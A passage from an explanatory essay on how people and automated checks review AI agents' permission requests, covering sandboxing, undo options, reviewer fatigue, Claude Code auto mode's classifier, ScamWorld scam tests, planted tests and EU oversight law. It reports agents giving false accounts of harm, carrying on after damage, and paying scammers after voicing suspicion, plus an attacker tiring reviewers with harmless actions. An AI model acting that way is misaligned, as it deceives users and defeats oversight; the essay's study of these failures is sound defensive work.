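A reviewer could **ask the agent why** it wants to take the action. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues responds to a deletion request by asking "why do you want to delete this?" If the reason is good, the programmer prefers to delete the file personally. Asking can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but a plausible reason can also lead a reviewer to drop a justified suspicion, as happened with the bank customers whom fraudsters had coached.

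The agent may not know that anything is wrong. Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted in some of the harmful cases, and in 68% of those it carried on as if nothing had happened, while in 11% it gave a false account. An agent misled by the supplier's note could truthfully reply that the auditor needs the report. Asking what the file was made from would be more useful, with the software supplying the answer from its own record.

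Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, software that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The changes appear to the agent to have taken effect. Before accepting them, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, which is much easier to judge than a command.

A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent saw the changes after each command and reversed the damage itself in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the damage as normal, for example when a script for deploying a program deleted the source files. The user could still keep the original files in those cases, but only by noticing the problem and rejecting the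 changes. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show how often people would do that.

Having the agent work on a copy doesn't protect a password it has already read, and it can't undo a sent email. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed. YoloFS can prompt the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, and it denies access if the user doesn't answer in time. An email can be saved as a draft first, which is the closest equivalent to working on a copy.

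**Allow once, with an undo.** An undo reduces the loss from a wrong approval, so it raises the refusal threshold and lets the reviewer reasonably approve riskier requests. The programmer in the earlier example loses 10 minutes by denying a harmless command. If an undo cut the repairs after a harmful command from two hours to 20 minutes, her threshold would rise from about 8% to 10/(10 + 20), or 33%.

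This works only if she notices the damage in time. Users noticed immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when they noticed. If she noticed in 83% of cases and otherwise lost the full two hours, the average loss would be 37 minutes and the threshold about 21%. The true share is probably lower than 83%, because people can't report damage they never discover.

The lottery experiments showed that people use a chance to change their minds. But an undo option helps only if it works, and 40% of the damage with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' reports was unrecoverable. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how. "You can restore these 14 files until Friday" would be far more useful than a general assurance that changes are reversible.

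**"Send it to someone else"** helps a user who can't judge the request, such as a programmer approving code she could not have written. Escalation worked for Alice's teller in New Zealand, but at CVS, repeated reports about one doctor allegedly led to no block. The request therefore has to reach somebody who can decide, and should stay on hold until they do.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39% of respondents used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. No experiment appears to have tested forwarding a permission prompt to another person. Many people who use an agent at home have no one suitable to ask, and at work a reviewer may forward requests that she should have refused.

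Reviewers also need more precise ways to refuse. Because agents often try another method after a refusal, Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding it to attempt anything that requires the password. In the invoice example, an agent that couldn't send the attachment might paste the same rows into the body of the email, so the reviewer needs a way to forbid that too.

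### The invoice prompt, redesigned

The table applies these ideas to the invoice request.

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Not shown | You asked for "summary totals only" |
| Action | Send report.csv to the auditor? | Email report.csv to the external auditor |
| Effect | Not shown | The file was built from raw invoice rows. Sending it would transfer them to the auditor. |
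| Evidence | Not shown | Links to the steps where the agent selected the rows and created the file |
| Can you undo it? | Not shown | No, you can't recall the email |
| Answers | Allow once; always allow; deny | Save as a draft; make a version with totals only; ask a colleague; send once; refuse and don't share these rows in any other way |

The first four rows of the new version follow the design that Hossain and colleagues tested, and the last two are inferences from the other evidence. The new version drops "Always allow" because approval of this email is little evidence that the next attachment will be safe. If the user doesn't answer, the software should keep the email as a draft.

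"Make a version with totals only" may be the most useful of the new answers, because it lets the user finish the task without approving the leak. The new file would still need checking, because the agent might leave some raw rows in it.

Five answers may be too many for a hurried reviewer. A designer could show the draft, the corrected version and the refusal first, and put the other two behind a menu. Sending the file would then take slightly longer than saving it, which seems reasonable for an irreversible action but would be irritating for a routine one.

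Researchers could test whether the extra answers help by showing all reviewers the facts in the new prompt but giving half of the reviewers only "allow" and "deny". They would need to follow each held or escalated request to its final decision, because a draft that the user sends unread an hour later is still a wrong approval.

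## How many requests to send to people, and how to test and support reviewers

In the invoice experiment, people spent a median of 33 seconds on each prompt that stated an action's consequence. At that speed, 200 prompts a day would take almost two hours, and few people would read the last one as carefully as the first. An organisation therefore has to decide which requests people should review and which it can leave to software.

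### When sending more requests catches fewer bad ones

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a system can become less safe by asking a person about more actions. In Turan's model, software gives each action a risk score and sends the reviewer every action above a cutoff. She stops every dangerous action at first, but her attention begins to run out after C reviews. The probability that she stops a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

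r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, and then her accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further review. From the 65th review on, she stops only one dangerous action in five.

Lowering the cutoff sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but she is more tired when each one arrives. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them labelled dangerous.

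| Reviews before attention declines (C) | Share of actions reviewed at the best cutoff | Dangerous actions that got through at that cutoff | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by taking many harmless actions before a malicious one. Suppose C is 25 and the software asks about 88% of harmless actions. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. If the software asks about only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer starts making more mistakes. After 250, she is as tired as she can get under either policy.

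All these results come from simulation. As Turan acknowledges, they follow directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and only a study of real people could show how quickly people tire. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and two thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous, far more than a real user would see.

In the model, a harmless request does damage only when it comes before a dangerous one. A reviewer who could start with the riskiest requests would lose nothing if more harmless ones were added to the end of the queue. Reviewers can do this with a batch of finished changes, but an agent usually asks about each action when it reaches it and waits for an answer.

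Sending fewer requests also helps only if the software chooses them well. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and C is 25. A reviewer who sees all 200 stops about 38% of the harmful ones on average. If she sees only 25, she stops every harmful request among them, so sending 25 is better only if they include more than 38% of the harmful requests. A random 25 would include about 13%.

People may also disagree about which requests are risky. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of different reviewers, it labeled 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one.

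There is some evidence that people's attention declines during a task. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, performance in tasks with rare targets often falls within 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. One study found that busy airport screeners detected less after ten minutes.

But tiredness doesn't seem to be the main reason people approve dangerous requests from agents. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when Turan's reviewer would have stopped all of them. If every tester had stayed that fresh, they would have stopped about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Yan's participants with fewer prompts approved more overreach. Limiting the number of requests helps reviewers keep recognising bad ones only if they could recognise them to begin with.

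### How Claude Code divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that replaced most permission prompts, now applies by default to interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, most reading, searching and editing within the user's project goes ahead unchecked, and a second AI model reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands. By default it blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to an outside service, changing a live production system, or irreversibly deleting files that existed before the session.

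When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software asks the user for a decision only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, or if the user has written a rule that requires a prompt for that kind of action. The user can also approve an action from a list of recently blocked ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check has two stages. A quick filter errs toward blocking, and a second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, using step-by-step reasoning.

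| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage raises both the criterion and sensitivity (d′), which goes from about 2.9 to 3.6 by the standard formula. But the figures for overreach come from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

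The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A teller has no such protection from a coached customer's story. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check got worse at catching overreach. But without them, it sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

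In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. Human reviewers make a similar mistake when they notice a warning sign and explain it away.

Suppose the check handles 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. At the rates for both stages, it would block about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. About 29% of the blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 0.2% of all actions, so a person who reviewed only the blocked ones would have good reason to read each carefully.

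Auto mode instead lets the agent try another route, which saves the user time but means that no person ever decides on most blocked actions. Repeated blocks do prompt the user, but these prompts may not seem alarming. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems. A user who finds this several times may start approving such prompts without reading them.

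### What people added to the check

Anthropic tested its check on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had planted among the testers' prompts. We can work out from Anthropic's published totals how often the check and the testers each caught commands that the other missed.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| Check missed it | 6 | 110 |

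The check missed 116 commands, and people stopped 6 of those. If people and the check had erred independently, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

If either the person or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Even if their errors had been independent, they would have stopped only 90.5%.

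This is strong evidence against adding a hurried person with no stake in the work, but it may not apply to a reviewer who has time and knows the task. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little idea which files mattered. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the check's misses on real overreach mostly came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. If a careful user stopped half of the overreach that the check missed, the catch rate would rise from 83% to about 92%.

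Anthropic accepts that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. To do that, a user needs a rule that requires a prompt for every such change. A rule that required a prompt only when the check's result was uncertain wouldn't help with the check's misses, because the check has already approved those actions.

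Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the planted test, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

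### Software that notices a problem and carries on

An AI system can also express a concern and then ignore it. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. No real money was involved. The agents took the final step, such as paying, in 11% to 35% of attempts, depending on which of six AI models they ran on.

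After raising a concern, the agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 attempts that involved a payment (23%), but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, then paid. Agents that went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for any unexpected fee below it.

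These agents were carrying out a task rather than checking somebody else's. When the same six models were asked directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. They also mislabelled up to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams. The direct question told the models what to look for, so their better performance doesn't prove that they had recognised the fraud when they paid. But it suggests that a separate check is safer than relying on an agent's own caution.

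Adding a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams cut the share of successful scams by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed by 3 points. Telling the models that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. Apparently, the models fell for scams more because they didn't consider fraud than because they didn't know real money was at stake.

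This is better evidence of overriding a suspicion than researchers have for people approving agents' actions, because the agents wrote down their concerns before they acted. But the reasoning an AI model writes down doesn't necessarily show what caused its decision. In 164 of the 220 successful scams where the agent had mentioned a specific risk, Wu and colleagues found that it did so only in its reasoning, so anyone who read just its messages would have missed the concern.

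If software replaces most human approval, somebody still has to check the software. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI and that people may struggle to verify the result. They list ways of verifying this oversight among the most urgent research needs. One way is to plant dangerous actions, which works for testing both people and software.

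### Planted tests and other support for reviewers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that companies expect people to catch agents' mistakes without giving them the means to do it. They propose many kinds of support, including planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and rewards for careful review, but didn't test any of them. Evidence from other jobs supports some kinds of support better than others.

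| Support | What researchers have tested | What we can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tests with feedback | Airport screeners' scores predict who finds smuggled items | That the tests make reviewers better |
| Credit for justified refusals that prove wrong | Consistent credit made auditors more sceptical in experiments | That it works for bank staff or agents' users |
| A named person to escalate to | No experiments | That it helps, judging from cases at banks |
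| A reviewer who doesn't gain from speed | No experiments with people | That it helps, judging from staff accounts and AI agents |

**Planted tests.** Many airports use software that adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that the system tells her when she has found or missed a planted image, and when she has raised an alarm over a bag without one.

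*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the planted images, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

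It is less clear whether the tests improve performance. The share of planted images that screeners found rose over the four years to 90% or more, which could reflect better skills. But the airport reused images, so screeners may have learned to recognise them, and there was no comparison group without feedback. The tests also make threats appear more often, which should help because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

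An organisation could plant permission prompts in the same way, showing a dangerous command that would never run. It would need many of them to judge one person fairly. Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between people before a score has consequences. Reaching that level at the airport took an average of 214 tests per screener. A programmer who answers 50 prompts a day, 2% of them planted, would need about ten months to answer 214 planted ones.

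A team of 20 programmers would reach it in 11 working days, and the organisation would then know the team's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. Planted prompts are therefore much better suited to testing a new prompt design than to ranking individuals. Using them for rankings would also make them feel like surveillance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

Airport tests of this kind usually measure only hits and misses. Under that scoring, a reviewer who refused every request would get a perfect score, so the planted requests should include some that look odd but are harmless. Before telling a reviewer that she missed a planted request, the software could ask whether anything had seemed wrong. If she noticed nothing, she may need a clearer prompt. If she had a doubt but approved the request anyway, she may need more time or authority.

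If an organisation plants too many fake dangerous commands, reviewers may start to treat dangerous commands as tests. For example, if 20 of 10,000 commands are really harmful and the organisation plants another 200, about 91% of the dangerous commands reviewers see will be fake. At airports, screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contained no planted image, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want covert tests to continue as well.

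**Credit for justified refusals.** The invented bank reviewer was right to refuse 212 suspicious requests even though only 12 were frauds. A manager who saw the 200 annoyed customers but not the 12 frauds she stopped would probably tell her to stop refusing. To prevent this, the bank could work out in advance what share of refused requests should turn out to be frauds, which here is about one in 18. If nine in ten of a team's refused requests turn out to be frauds, the team is probably approving many requests it should refuse.

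The experiments on auditors support giving this credit consistently rather than occasionally. Those auditors were judging written cases, so we can only infer that the same policy would change what a teller or programmer does. The credit should depend on the reasons a reviewer recorded when she refused, because if she gets credit for every refusal, she has no reason to approve anything.

One way to support reviewers is to give them **a named person to escalate to**. Escalation worked for Alice's teller but allegedly not for the CVS pharmacists. This suggests that the named person needs enough time to investigate the request, as well as the authority to decide. Nobody has tested this in an experiment.

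For AI agents, the automated check could keep the work manageable. In the example with 10,000 actions, it blocked about 57. One engineer could review those in less than five hours at five minutes each, while reading all 10,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours. The organisation would also need someone to cover when that engineer is away.

A company could test this by giving half its teams the name and number of such a person and planting the same suspicious requests with every team. If having a named contact helps, the teams that have one should escalate more of the dangerous requests but not many more of the harmless ones.

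A programmer with a deadline benefits from approving an agent's request, much as a pharmacist with a speed target benefits from filling a prescription. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving oversight to somebody who doesn't benefit from the approval. ScamWorld offers some support, because the models it tested were much better at identifying scams when they had no task to finish, but this may not hold for people.

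An independent reviewer doesn't know what the user meant. She also isn't affected by the delay, so she may refuse too many requests. The two could share the decision, with the user confirming whether the action is part of the task and the reviewer deciding whether its effects are acceptable. This would be too slow for ordinary commands, but it could suit a change to a hospital's patient records.

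Breaks and rotation are easier to arrange. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes. That fits the evidence that attention declines over time, but the study didn't compare rotation intervals.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon make some of this compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, those people must be able to

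- watch for anomalies and interpret what the system produces,
- stay alert to automation bias,
- intervene in the system's operation,
- disregard, override or reverse its output.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

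A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Whether the duties cover an AI agent depends on what the agent does. The new regulation lists agentic AI among the technologies that official assessment bodies may be approved to assess, so lawmakers evidently expect some agents to count as high-risk, though one that tidies a programmer's files probably won't.

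Article 14 deals mainly with what reviewers are able to do, but many people who approved bad requests were able to refuse them. Most people who heard that they could keep their phones still handed them over. Being alert to automation bias may not help much either, since developers who knew of security problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what is required of them at every decision. A regulator could check this by asking for the results of planted tests, including how many harmless requests the reviewers refused.

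### Whether oversight duties create somebody to blame

Critics could object that a duty of human oversight mainly provides someone to blame. A company could put an employee in front of a stream of unreadable prompts, give her two seconds for each, and point to her approval when something goes wrong. The company would then have less reason to improve the prompts or pay for a better check. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related objection, that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, although developers and employers should share it.

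Blame can also lead people to refuse requests they should approve, as it may have done among American pharmacists. A worker who is personally liable for an agent's actions but has no time to check them would have a similar reason to refuse anything unusual.

Removing the duty altogether may leave nobody with the authority to stop an action. Ms. W's tellers might have done more if the bank had clearly told one of them that the decision was hers. The objection is therefore about who should have the duty. Britain's reimbursement rules make the bank pay, not the teller, and several banks responded by changing their systems. A company that had to pay for the harm its agents did, no matter who had clicked "allow", would have a similar reason to give its reviewers time and readable prompts.

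Planted tests could also help investigators judge individual reviewers more fairly. If most trained staff approve the same kind of request under the same conditions, as most of Anthropic's testers did, one employee's approval is weak evidence that she was careless, and an investigator should look first at the prompt and the workload. It is reasonable to ask her why she approved the request if nearly all of her colleagues would have stopped it.
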